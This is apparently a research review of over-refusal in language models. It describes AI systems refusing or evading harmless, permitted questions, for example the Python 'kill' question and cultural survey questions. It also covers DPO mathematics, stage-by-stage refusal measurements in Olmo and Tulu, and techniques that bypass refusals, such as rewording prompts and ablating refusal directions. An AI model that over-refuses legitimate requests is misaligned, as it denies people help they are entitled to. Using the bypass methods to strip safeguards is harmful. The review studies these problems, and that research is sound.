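# Refusal as a trained preference in language models, and whether preference data from one domain can reduce it

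## The claim, its four parts and how refusal is trained

Large language models learn to predict text by training on very large collections of it, and developers train them further to act as assistants. Most assistants refuse some requests, meaning they explicitly state that they will not answer. Developers want refusals when someone asks for help with a bombing or a fraud, but assistants also refuse harmless and legitimate questions, which researchers call over-refusal. One popular explanation of over-refusal is that safety training gives the model a general preference for withholding answers, that the underlying knowledge is intact, and that training examples from a particular field, such as medicine or network security, can bring the answers back.

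A common example is the question "How can I kill a Python process?" Python is a programming language, and "killing" a process is the ordinary term for stopping a running program. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) reports that after standard fine-tuning, LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from Meta, apologised and declined to help with "illegal or harmful activities".

That reply has two possible explanations. The model may have been able to answer, but training made an apology more probable than the answer, which researchers call suppression. Or the model may have lacked the knowledge or skill to give a good answer, in which case the refusal reflects a capability gap. Both explanations predict the same apology, so the apology alone cannot show which is correct.

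Suppression fits the Python question much better. In the same experiment, a version of the model whose training examples included reflection on the query before the answer treated the question as one about programming and gave the right command. Training on a half-and-half mix produced a reply in between, which advised against killing the process and suggested restarting the computer. That comes close to evasion, a reply that does not refuse but avoids the question by being generic, changing the subject or sending the user elsewhere. Examples of reflecting before answering are unlikely to teach operating-system commands, so the model presumably had the knowledge already. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's usual replies can badly understate its ability, though the finding concerns wrong answers in mathematics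 rather than refusals. Every reply from Olmo-3-7B, an open model that had not yet had any training as an assistant, was given the same fixed opening, little more than the word "Okay". Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%, with no change to the model itself.

Python is an easy case because these models can clearly write some Python. When the question is about a drug dose or a point of military doctrine, the model may both tend to refuse and lack the correct answer.

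### Four claims that can come apart

The popular explanation bundles together four claims. Any of them could be false while the others hold, and different observations bear on each.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models acquire refusal after pretraining, the first and largest training stage | Almost no refusals at the end of pretraining, then a rise at an identifiable later stage | Models that refuse before anyone has given them safety examples |
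| Refusal is one general disposition | Training on one subject shifts refusal on unrelated subjects too | Refusal rates that move separately from subject to subject |
| Preference data from a field reduces refusal in that field | Fewer refusals after such training, and a smaller drop after the same amount of unrelated data | No drop, or an equal drop from any data that favours answering |
| Refusal does not reflect missing ability | Correct answers once the refusals stop, with no new facts supplied | Wrong or invented answers once the refusals stop |

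The second and third claims are harder to reconcile than the popular version suggests. If refusal were a single disposition, any examples that favour answering should reduce it in every field, and medical data would have no special effect on medical refusals. If refusal instead consists of many separate habits, medical data is well suited to reducing medical refusals, but there is no general preference for it to act on. Someone who holds both claims has to say that the disposition is general and that data from one field is merely a convenient way to reduce it. In that case, training on the data should also weaken refusals in other fields, including refusals worth keeping.

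The third and fourth claims are hard to separate for a more practical reason, which is that examples of good medical answers contain medical facts. A model that begins to answer medical questions after training on these examples may have become less reluctant, learned some facts, or both. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs test questions whose answers do not appear in the training data, or an earlier version of the same model that already answered the test questions correctly.

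### "Should not" and "cannot"

Assistants also learn to decline things they are unable to do, which complicates the fourth claim. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals by reason. "Should not" refusals apply rules against illegal requests, exposing private information, infringing copyright, spreading hazardous knowledge, producing explicit content or breaking the developer's instructions. "Cannot" refusals result from a limit. The model may be unable to produce images, lack the skill for a long calculation, or lack a fact because the event happened after its training data ended. The request may also rest on a false premise or leave out something the model needs, such as the program it is asked to fix. The full scheme has 16 categories and excludes replies that fail to do the task without declining it, including evasive ones.

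The wording of a refusal doesn't reliably show which sort it is. LLaMA's reply about Python used the word "cannot" but gave a rule about harm as the reason. Some requests fit both sorts. For example, a text-only model asked for a gory picture has a content rule against it and is also unable to draw. Many refusals in the public training datasets that von Recum and colleagues searched give no reason, so a reader has to guess it from the request.

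People often disagree about how to categorise a refusal. When four annotators independently labelled 501 refusals, agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.42 to 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All four chose the same single category in 27% of cases, and in about a tenth of cases they used four or more categories between them. The researchers deliberately picked varied and unusual examples, so everyday refusals are probably easier to sort. Even so, reading refusals cannot establish the fourth claim, so the evidence has to come from what a model produces when it does answer.

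Another possibility lies between suppression and a capability gap. Developers train "cannot" refusals partly to stop models from inventing facts. A model could overapply this training as easily as its training about harm, and decline to answer because it supposedly lacks knowledge that it actually has. von Recum and colleagues describe both kinds of refusal as behaviour that models learn after pretraining. This is the conventional view, which they state as background and do not test.

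### The stages of training

Pretraining adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it can predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) throughout a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly. Given a question, it may answer it, or it may add more questions in the style of an exam paper. Any later training is called post-training.

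Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers write or collect prompts, each with an example reply, and train the model to make those replies more probable. Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline requests judged harmful or to soften its answers to them. In its simplest form, it uses more of these examples, each pairing a dangerous request with a refusal.

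A model can learn to refuse from a few hundred safety examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) fine-tuned four base models, each on 1,024 general instructions and 256 safety examples. Afterwards, Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 2% of the prompts in each of two harmful sets. It also complied with only 39% and 41% of the prompts in two sets of harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it apologised and said it could not help with anything that might cause damage.

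Kim and Kim then changed only the wording of the 256 safety replies, deleting the stock apology and keeping the explanation of what was wrong with the request. Compliance with the two harmless sets rose to 71% and 60%. Compliance with the harmful sets stayed at 2% on the first and rose from 2% to 6% on the second. The model's average over six general ability tests changed little, from 54.1 to 53.3. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. So a base model can acquire a broad tendency to refuse from a few hundred examples, and how broad it is depends on how those examples are worded as well as which requests they refuse. This is good evidence that post-training is sufficient to produce over-refusal. It does not show whether base models ever refuse without post-training, and general ability tests do not measure how well a model would have answered the questions it refused.

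Preference training comes next. It uses preference data, which consists of prompts, each paired with a preferred and a rejected response. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies and mark the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The assistant then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Developers also use reinforcement learning without human raters, for example by checking whether a reply gets a sum right, and on such tasks a refusal gets no reward.

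### The DPO loss and the refusal margin

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the reinforcement learning problem just described, in which a model maximises reward minus a penalty for drift. The best possible solution has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by an exponential function of that reply's reward. One can turn this relation around and express the reward through the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. A standard model of human choice, due to Bradley and Terry, holds that the chance of a rater preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. In the difference, the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss, the quantity that training tries to make small,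 written entirely in probabilities that the language model itself supplies:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l))\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred ("winning") response and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference data, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole response $y$ after the prompt $x$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. $\Delta(y)$ is therefore how much the log-probability of $y$ has risen since this stage began, and is negative if it has fallen. The function $\sigma(z) =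 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference. With a smaller $\beta$, the model has to move further from the reference to reduce the loss by the same amount.

To apply this to refusals, take pairs in which the preferred response answers the question and the rejected response refuses. The refusal margin measures how much more probable the model finds the refusal:

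$$m_\theta(x) = \log \pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{refusal}}\mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{answer}}\mid x)$$

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. A margin of 0 means the two responses are equally probable, and each additional nat multiplies the odds of refusal by about 2.7. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantity as the "refusal preference margin".

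With this definition, the DPO loss for a single pair simplifies to $-\log\sigma(\beta\,(m_{\mathrm{ref}} - m_\theta))$, where $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the margin in the reference model. The loss depends only on how far the margin has fallen since training began, not on its current value.

A worked example with $\beta = 0.1$ makes the consequence plain. Suppose that before training the answer has log-probability −40 and the refusal −10.

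| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the answer | −40 | −35 |
| Log-probability of the refusal | −10 | −20 |
| Refusal margin (nats) | 30 | 15 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.201 |

Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. After training, the answer's log-probability has risen by 5 nats and the refusal's has fallen by 10. The expression becomes $0.1 \times (5 + 10) = 1.5$, and the loss falls by more than two thirds, to $-\log\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.201$. The refusal's log-probability is still 15 nats higher, so the refusal is about 3.3 million times more probable than that answer.

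Rafailov and colleagues show that training also weakens as it proceeds, because each pair's weight in the update shrinks as the pair's loss falls. In the example, the weight starts at 0.5 and has fallen to 0.18 with half the distance still to cover. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, proved how low the loss must go before the order of a pair reverses. For this pair the threshold is $-\log\sigma(0.1 \times 30)$, or about 0.049, which is roughly a quarter of the loss at the halfway point.

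This happens in real training runs too. Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small research model, with DPO on a public dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harm. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked the wrong way round, even though the loss had been falling steadily. Most of the improvement came from widening the gap on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. A study that reports only a falling loss therefore has not shown that its model refuses less.

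The margin compares only two particular strings, and long strings are improbable because they are long. A three-paragraph answer will usually be less probable than a one-line apology, even in a model that nearly always answers, because the probability of answering is spread over many wordings. The example above could describe such a model. Changes in the margin are easier to interpret than its level, but the surest way to measure refusal is still to generate replies from the model and count the refusals.

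Researchers who want a number without generating full replies have tried other shortcuts, and these do not measure quite the same thing:

- *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability that a reply opens with "I can't". That opening accounts for about 88% of refusals in a set of 11,000 labelled replies from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. As a way of telling refusals from other replies it scored 0.764, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
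- *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a whole list of stock phrases. The list includes "No,", which also opens plenty of straightforward answers.

Results that different papers label "refusal probability" may therefore not be comparable. This matters most where researchers have measured refusal margins before and after training on small, targeted datasets.

### What "preference" means

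The preferences in preference data are those of the person or model that compared the replies. When researchers say that a trained model "prefers" to refuse, they mean that it gives refusals a higher probability than answers over some range of prompts. Chen, Hao and colleagues use the word this way, for a difference between two logarithms. The word describes a behavioural tendency and does not imply that the model feels reluctance or has any experience, so someone who doubts that machines have experiences can accept all four claims.

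Training can strengthen the tendency to refuse on prompts where nobody intended it to. Chen, Hao and colleagues studied the gradients of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the directions in which individual training examples push its parameters. Harmful requests paired with refusals all push in much the same direction. For a harmless question that merely sounds risky, this shared direction is closer to the change that would make the model refuse than to the change that would make it answer. They proved that when this match is close enough, a small training step on harmful requests also raises the refusal margin on the harmless question. This can happen even when the training set includes correct, helpful answers to such questions. The result lends some support to the second claim, since refusal spreads from one kind of prompt to another, but it spreads through surface resemblance. A model could refuse everything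 that sounds violent, including harmless questions, and still discuss tax law or medicine freely.

### Early signs of avoidance

The idea that training data sets a model's level of caution dates back at least to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, collected two separate sets of human comparisons. For helpfulness, paid workers asked the model for help with ordinary text tasks and picked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the worse reply, so that the researchers could train against it.

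The two sets conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other, so it systematically gave a higher score to the reply that the other group of raters had rated lower. Bai and colleagues warned that too much weight on avoiding harm leads to replies that are safe but don't address the person's needs. Assistants trained only on helpfulness engaged readily but were far easier to provoke into harmful output. Models trained on a mixture helped where that was appropriate and politely refused harmful requests. Larger reward models were much less sensitive to the exact proportions of the mixture.

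The harmlessness conversations got worse as they went along because the workers kept choosing the worse reply, and Bai and colleagues conceded that such data is "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior". It contains many examples of what to avoid and presumably few good answers to delicate questions. After this training, the smaller models scored worse on standard tests, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored about the same or better. At least at those sizes, a model could learn to refuse without a general loss of skill.

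DPO made this kind of experiment easier to repeat, and Kim and Lee (2024) measured the avoidance in *Adversarial DPO*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on dialogues, then applied ordinary DPO to make its replies less toxic. They tested it on conversations in which people had tried to draw out offensive remarks, and on friendly small talk.

| Share of replies | Before DPO | After DPO |
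|---|---|---|
| Toxic, provocative conversations | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| Evasive, provocative conversations | 35.1% | 56.0% |
| Evasive, ordinary conversations | 9.4% | 23.7% |
| Coherent, ordinary conversations | 91.3% | 81.5% |

The toxicity almost disappeared, but the model more often gave replies such as "I don't know" and "I don't understand". The share of evasive replies more than doubled even in the third row's conversations, where nobody was provoking the model and there was almost no toxicity to remove (0.2% beforehand). A count of explicit refusals would have missed much of this evasion.

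Kim and Lee suggest that a vague reply is a safe choice for a model in training, because it earns a moderate reward whichever way the comparison goes. The DPO loss allows such replies to become more likely. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, point out that the loss falls as the gap between the two responses widens, even if the preferred response does not become more probable. In the worked example, suppose the answer had fallen from −40 to −45 and the refusal from −10 to −30. The loss would be the same 0.201, although both responses had become less likely. The lost probability must go to other replies, possibly including generic evasions. Data meant to reduce refusals could therefore, in principle, turn them into evasions.

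These figures come from one training run on a small model, with GPT-4 as the judge of evasiveness. The preference labels came from a safety-trained chat model and may have passed on some of its caution. Toxicity can be lowered without making a model much more evasive. Kim and Lee used a different starting model and a modified loss that explicitly penalised toxic replies. In the provocative conversations, toxicity fell from 13.3% to 1.2%, while evasiveness rose only from 31.7% to 33.9%. In ordinary conversation, evasiveness rose from 2.2% to 2.7%.

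## Olmo and Tulu: refusal measured after each training stage

To find out which stage of training makes a model refuse, researchers need copies of the model saved after each stage. Most companies release only the finished assistant. For its Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 models, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI also releases the training data and the copies saved after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning.

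Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tested these copies and models from other developers on questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa. They concluded that the models often contained accurate information about what people in those countries think, and that post-training stopped them from including it in their answers. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the paper's title suggests, but the refusal rates they measured are useful even if the conclusion is wrong.

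### Survey questions in three tiers

The 864 questions come from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, which ask members of the public to pick a point on a scale. Zahraei and colleagues put the questions to 26 models for each of 16 countries. They then compared each model's answer about, say, Jordan with the average answer that Jordanians gave. They sorted the questions by how likely safety training was to have targeted the topic:

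- 47 benign questions, such as how important family is
- 788 moderate questions about values
- 29 sensitive questions, on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance

The fully trained models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. The difference of 11.5 percentage points is excess refusal, which Zahraei and colleagues call the "safety tax". It varied widely between models, reaching 37.6 points in ALLaM-7B, a model built for Arabic, and was not reliably related to model size.

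A refusal rate of 12.4% is high for questions about family and leisure. The count includes replies that open with "As an AI" or decline to offer personal opinions, so some of these refusals probably come from training about what an assistant is rather than about harm. Those are closer to "cannot" refusals than to "should not" refusals, in the terms used by von Recum and colleagues.

The refusal counts also contain errors. A small language model labelled the replies, and when three people checked 500 that it had labelled as refusals, they found that 27.2% contained an answer. Typically, such a reply disclaimed any knowledge and then gave a number. When Zahraei and colleagues recounted with an automatic check for these cases, average excess refusal across all 26 models fell from 7.3 to 6.2 points, with most of the change in two verbose models. The contrast between sensitive and benign questions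 therefore remains, but the rate for any one model is less certain.

### Reading an answer from a refusal

A model that refuses gives no answer to compare with the survey, so Zahraei and colleagues looked at the probabilities it assigned to the possible first tokens of its response. The model assigns a probability to each number on the survey scale even if it then writes "I" and goes on to apologise.

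Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 4 and the model gives those four numbers probabilities of 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.003. Together they make up only 1% of the total. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and the average answer they imply is 2.9. The score compares this figure, $\hat{y}$, with the average human answer:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y_{\text{human}}|}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}$$

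Here $y_{\max}$ and $y_{\min}$ are the ends of the scale. If people in that country averaged 2.6, the score is $1 - 0.3/3 = 0.9$. A score of 1 is a perfect match with the human average, and 0 is the largest possible difference from it. For questions the model answered, $\hat{y}$ is the answer it gave.

On sensitive questions, the readings taken from refusals scored 0.718 and the freely given answers scored 0.690. This is the central evidence for suppression, since it suggests that the withheld answers were at least as good as those given freely. The difference is small, less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because a reading can fall between two options, while an answer must be one of them.

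A better comparison measures refusals and answers the same way and compares them within each question. Refusals were still closer to human answers on sensitive questions, by 0.025 (p = 0.025), but slightly further away on moderate questions, by 0.007. Zahraei and colleagues also measured the distance between the full distribution of probabilities and the distribution of human answers, where 0 means identical. Refusals were again closer, at 0.259 compared with 0.320 for answers.

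That comparison of spreads pools all 26 models, so the refusals and answers to a given question may come from different models. The result is less clear within individual models. Refusals beat answers on average score in 19 of the 23 post-trained models, and on the distance between spreads in 11 of the 17 fully trained models with enough of both to compare. If refusals and answers were equally likely to come out ahead in each model, refusals would do so in 11 or more of the 17 about one time in six.

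It is harder to establish whether the reading means anything when the model is about to refuse. On answered questions, the most probable number matched the model's answer 92.5% of the time. But answers usually begin with the number, so a close match is unsurprising and is little evidence about cases where the model was about to write an apology. The readings also depend on how the options are labelled. When Zahraei and colleagues reversed the order of the labels for one Tulu model, the score on a sensitive question changed by 0.147 on average, about five times the difference between refusals and answers. They therefore treat the measure as valid only for averages over many questions, and it cannot show that a model "knew" the answer to any particular one.

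### More refusals, similar accuracy

The results for Olmo's 32-billion-parameter model come from English prompts that asked the model to imagine being a citizen of the country, and they do not depend on these readings.

| OLMo-32B, after | Sensitive questions refused | Accuracy score of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.093 | 0.599 |
| DPO | 0.186 | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.357 | 0.667 |

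Refusal nearly quadrupled, and the remaining answers were no worse. This is what one would expect if later training had made the model refuse more often without damaging what it had learned. The increase also supports the claim that post-training adds refusals, although the base model already refused 20.5% of these questions.

The accuracy column covers fewer questions at each stage. If the model stopped answering the questions it was worst at, its average could stay the same even if its knowledge had declined. Zahraei and colleagues checked for this in the smaller Olmo model using only items that every copy had answered. Accuracy on those items still rose, from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after DPO, so damage to the underlying knowledge is unlikely, at least for the questions that the models kept answering.

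Zahraei and colleagues attribute refusal mostly to DPO, but in Olmo-32B, reinforcement learning added 17 percentage points of refusal and DPO added 9. Their other evidence is an internal feature in Tulu that was active on 28.6% of sensitive items and no benign ones. Switching it off changed which answer the model favored on sensitive questions. That test covered only the copies saved after DPO and after reinforcement learning, so it cannot show that the feature was absent before DPO. The feature also had no reliable counterpart in Olmo or Llama.

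### Eleven suppressed questions and nine wrong answers

Zahraei and colleagues divided the 29 sensitive questions by how often models refused them and how accurate the models were when they did answer. Models often refused eleven of the questions but were accurate when they answered, which looks like suppression. They readily answered another nine but got them wrong, which Zahraei and colleagues call representational bias. They rarely refused the last nine and answered them accurately.

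Preference data that favours answering over refusing can help only with the eleven questions where the model withheld answers that are likely to be good. The model rarely refuses the nine questions it gets wrong, so training it to refuse less would leave those wrong answers unchanged. Correcting them requires examples that contain the right information. Preference pairs that favour a right answer over a wrong one could supply it, but that would teach the model facts, not reduce its reluctance to answer.

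A statistical clustering method separated the eleven heavily refused questions from the nine wrongly answered ones without a hand-picked cutoff for refusal, but the researchers chose the line between accurate and inaccurate answers themselves. Their description of the topics is less well supported. They present questions about homosexuality as typical of suppression, with "reasonably accurate" answers, and questions about gender equality as typical of wrong answers. Yet the average accuracy of the answers was 0.58 for both topics, while the refusal rate was 0.42 for homosexuality and 0.22 for gender equality.

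The paper includes a brief remark that "targeted curation of DPO preference data" partly unlocks the eleven suppressed questions, but it reports no experiment in which anyone trained a model on such data. The remark is a proposal, and the study does not test the third of the four claims, that preference data from a field reduces refusal in that field.

Zahraei and colleagues did test a change of wording, asking how an average person from the country would respond instead of asking the model to imagine being that person. Refusals of sensitive questions fell from 24.1% to 17.6% on average, and accuracy rose. One Olmo model refused to say, as a Jordanian, whether university matters more for boys than for girls. When asked about the average Jordanian, it answered 3 on a four-point scale, exactly the survey average. The new wording added no facts, so the model must already have had some basis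 for its answer. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, who did not focus on refusal, similarly found in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* that models gave answers better suited to a culture when the prompt named it explicitly.

The rewording gets round a refusal, but it also turns a request for an opinion into a question of fact, which an assistant trained not to claim opinions can answer more easily. The rewording also moved the answers closer to each country's average, but they matched the range of opinion within the country less well.

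Zahraei and colleagues also altered the models' internal activity as the models generated text. In a Llama model, they could move the refusal rate on 20 items anywhere from 0% to 100%. The unaltered model refused only three of the 20, so most of that range consists of refusals the intervention added. At one of the settings that eliminated refusals, an automatic check classed 11 of the 20 replies as incoherent. A different intervention in Tulu turned refusals into answers in 42 of 48 cases, drawn from eight questions. These tests show that refusal can change while the rest of the model stays the same. They measure refusals rather than correct answers, so they are weaker evidence about the model's knowledge.

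### The wider set of questions, and GPT-5

The researchers picked the 29 questions themselves, and 29 is a small basis for a general claim. To check their choice, they had three language models rate all 864 questions for sensitivity. The top quarter contained 222 questions, including all 29 originals. On this larger set, the difference in average score between refusals and answers disappeared (−0.000, p = 0.994). The difference in distance from the human spread remained but was less than half as large.

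Zahraei and colleagues conclude that suppression affects the narrow range of topics that safety training targets, rather than sensitive topics in general. They could be right, but they did not measure what the training had targeted. The original result may instead have depended on which 29 questions they chose. Since the training data for Olmo and Tulu is public, someone could count how often each topic appears in the safety examples and check whether suppression is stronger for topics that appear more often.

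The evidence on whether models refuse because they lack information is mixed. Comparing countries, models refused most often on questions about Palestine, where they were also most accurate, which is hard to explain if ignorance causes refusals. However, models that refused sensitive questions more often tended to be less accurate on the ones they answered (a correlation of −0.61).

OpenAI's GPT-5 had almost no excess refusal. It refused sensitive questions 2.9 points less often than benign ones and had the highest accuracy on sensitive questions of any model in the study. Post-training therefore does not inevitably cause excess refusal. This result does not show whether the other models could have given good answers to the questions they refused, because GPT-5 may know more than they do.

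### The developers' own safety tests

The Allen Institute also measured refusal after each stage, using harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) found that supervised fine-tuning accounts for a good part of Tulu's caution. When they removed the safety examples from this stage, the 8-billion-parameter model's average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, and its other skills stayed roughly the same.

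Supervised fine-tuning also seems to be the more efficient way to teach refusal. In *Refusal Tokens* (2024), including about 2,000 refusal examples in supervised fine-tuning raised a model's refusal rate on one set of time-related questions from 0.121 to 0.668. Adding about as many to the DPO data produced a rate of only 0.216, even though they made up a larger share of that data.

The institute's models then showed the reverse of what Zahraei and colleagues found. The table combines figures from Lambert and colleagues and from the institute's later technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025). "Disguised" prompts are worded like attempts to trick the model, whether or not the underlying request is harmful.

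| Model and test (%) | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B: harmful requests refused, one family of tricks | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct: disguised harmful prompts refused | 80.9 | 72.5 | 69.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct: disguised harmless prompts answered | 88.1 | 96.4 | 98.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct: disguised harmful prompts refused | 83.5 | 51.5 | 60.5 |
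| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct: disguised harmless prompts answered | 86.9 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

DPO reduced refusals in every row. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, over-refusal of disguised harmless prompts fell from 13.1% to 0.4%, but the model also refused far fewer of the harmful ones.

These appear to be the same model lines in which Zahraei and colleagues saw excess refusal rise at DPO. If both sets of figures are right, DPO made the models more willing to answer disguised requests and less willing to answer delicate survey questions. That counts against the second of the four claims, that refusal is one general disposition, because if it were, both refusal rates should have moved in the same direction. The two kinds of refusal may have little in common beyond the wording, since one concerns help with something dangerous and the other often concerns whether an AI should voice an opinion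 at all.

The preference data may explain the drop. Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o rate candidate replies for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not harmlessness, so replies got no credit for being cautious. Rating for honesty might also lower the scores of replies in which the model claims to be Jordanian and to hold opinions. That would increase refusals on the survey questions, though nobody has tested this.

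In about half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the preferred response comes from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from a much smaller Qwen model. In the institute's tests, Qwen3-32B answered 99.3% of the disguised harmless prompts and refused only 25.7% of the harmful ones. DPO moved the large Olmo model towards both figures. Olmo may have picked up Qwen's lower caution along with its skills.

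DPO can change a disposition even when the preference pairs are not about it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked how often Olmo-3-7B wrongly agreed with the user. The rate more than doubled during DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Training on the Qwen pairs alone raised it more than training on the GPT-judged pairs.

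The effect of DPO also depends on the model it starts from. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) followed five models through supervised fine-tuning and DPO on Arabic safety data. On what appear to be the harmless prompts, DPO raised the refusal rate in Llama from 22.0% to 31.3%, lowered it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.6% to 13.7%, and left it almost unchanged in ALLaM at about 16%.

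Reinforcement learning also has inconsistent effects on refusal. It slightly reduced over-refusal in the smaller Olmo model in the table, but sharply increased refusal in a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model that reasons at length before answering. The institute released this larger model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued training and released it again at 2,300 steps. Between the two releases, refusals of disguised harmful prompts rose from 25.6% to 71.7%, while the share of disguised harmless prompts that the model answered fell from 99.7% to 92.3%. The additional steps reused the same training prompts, so new safety examples cannot explain the change.

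## Pretrained models that refuse before any safety training

Olmo's 32-billion-parameter base model already refused 20.5% of the sensitive survey questions that Zahraei and colleagues put to it. If models learned to refuse only in post-training, that figure should have been close to zero, as researchers in 2024 commonly assumed it would be. For example, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) states that "base models do not refuse harmful requests".

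The study's own measurements complicate that statement. In assistants, it traced refusal to a single pattern of internal activity, the "refusal direction", which is strong when a request is harmful and weak when it is harmless. The base models showed much the same pattern. On this account, pretraining teaches a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and safety fine-tuning then teaches it to use that distinction to refuse.

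### Three base models and their assistants

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether base models answer everything. They gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Meta's first LLaMA (7 billion), and to an assistant built from each. They then counted the replies that opened with stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI".

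| Average over three models | Base models | Assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 48% | 90% |
| Harmless requests refused | 3% | 3% |

The format of the prompt probably matters a great deal. A base model only continues text, so Kissane and colleagues laid out each instruction as a turn in a conversation, with a label showing that an assistant would speak next. The exact format used for Qwen's assistant version also worked with the base model. Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense until they altered the labels slightly. For LLaMA, they left out the usual introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, because it might itself have prompted refusals. The earlier study gave its base models only the instruction when it examined their internal activity, so the text contained no assistant who might refuse. Kissane and colleagues warn that small edits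 to a prompt can change a base model's behaviour considerably, and they put little weight on the exact figure of 48%.

Strengthening the refusal direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests, and some harmless ones too. Suppressing it in the Qwen and Gemma base models almost eliminated their refusals. The direction taken from an assistant worked in its base model, so fine-tuning seemed to have strengthened a mechanism that was already there.

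The reverse transfer works less well. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) took the refusal direction from base models and found that it generally failed to control refusal in their fine-tuned versions, including those of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2. This difference could arise if post-training keeps part of the base model's refusal mechanism and adds to it. The fine-tuned model's direction would then include enough of the original mechanism to work in the base model, but the base model's direction would lack the additions.

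In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that three other base models refused part of a set of harmful queries: Llama-3-8B refused 48.0%, Qwen-2.5-7B 35.2% and Mistral-7B 15.6%. In each model, the researchers identified a set of components, less than 1% of the total, that these refusals depended on. With those components disabled, the models refused less than 1% of a second set of harmful requests and complied with about 90%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen components had a much smaller effect.

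That is good evidence that the refusals have identifiable causes inside the model. It is weaker evidence for a dedicated refusal mechanism, because repeated searches of the same model found sets of components that overlapped by only 26%. The search also selected components for their ability to produce refusals together, so some sets may consist of components that normally do other work.

### LLaMA 1 and the contamination objection

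Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were both released after ChatGPT. People have copied ChatGPT's refusals all over the web, so a model pretrained on web text from 2023 could have learned to refuse from them. Commenters on the post by Kissane and colleagues also doubted that these were base models in the usual sense. Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Alibaba reported mixing instruction data into the pretraining of Qwen2, the next version of Qwen, as it had for earlier Qwen models, and adding synthetic text written by Qwen models.

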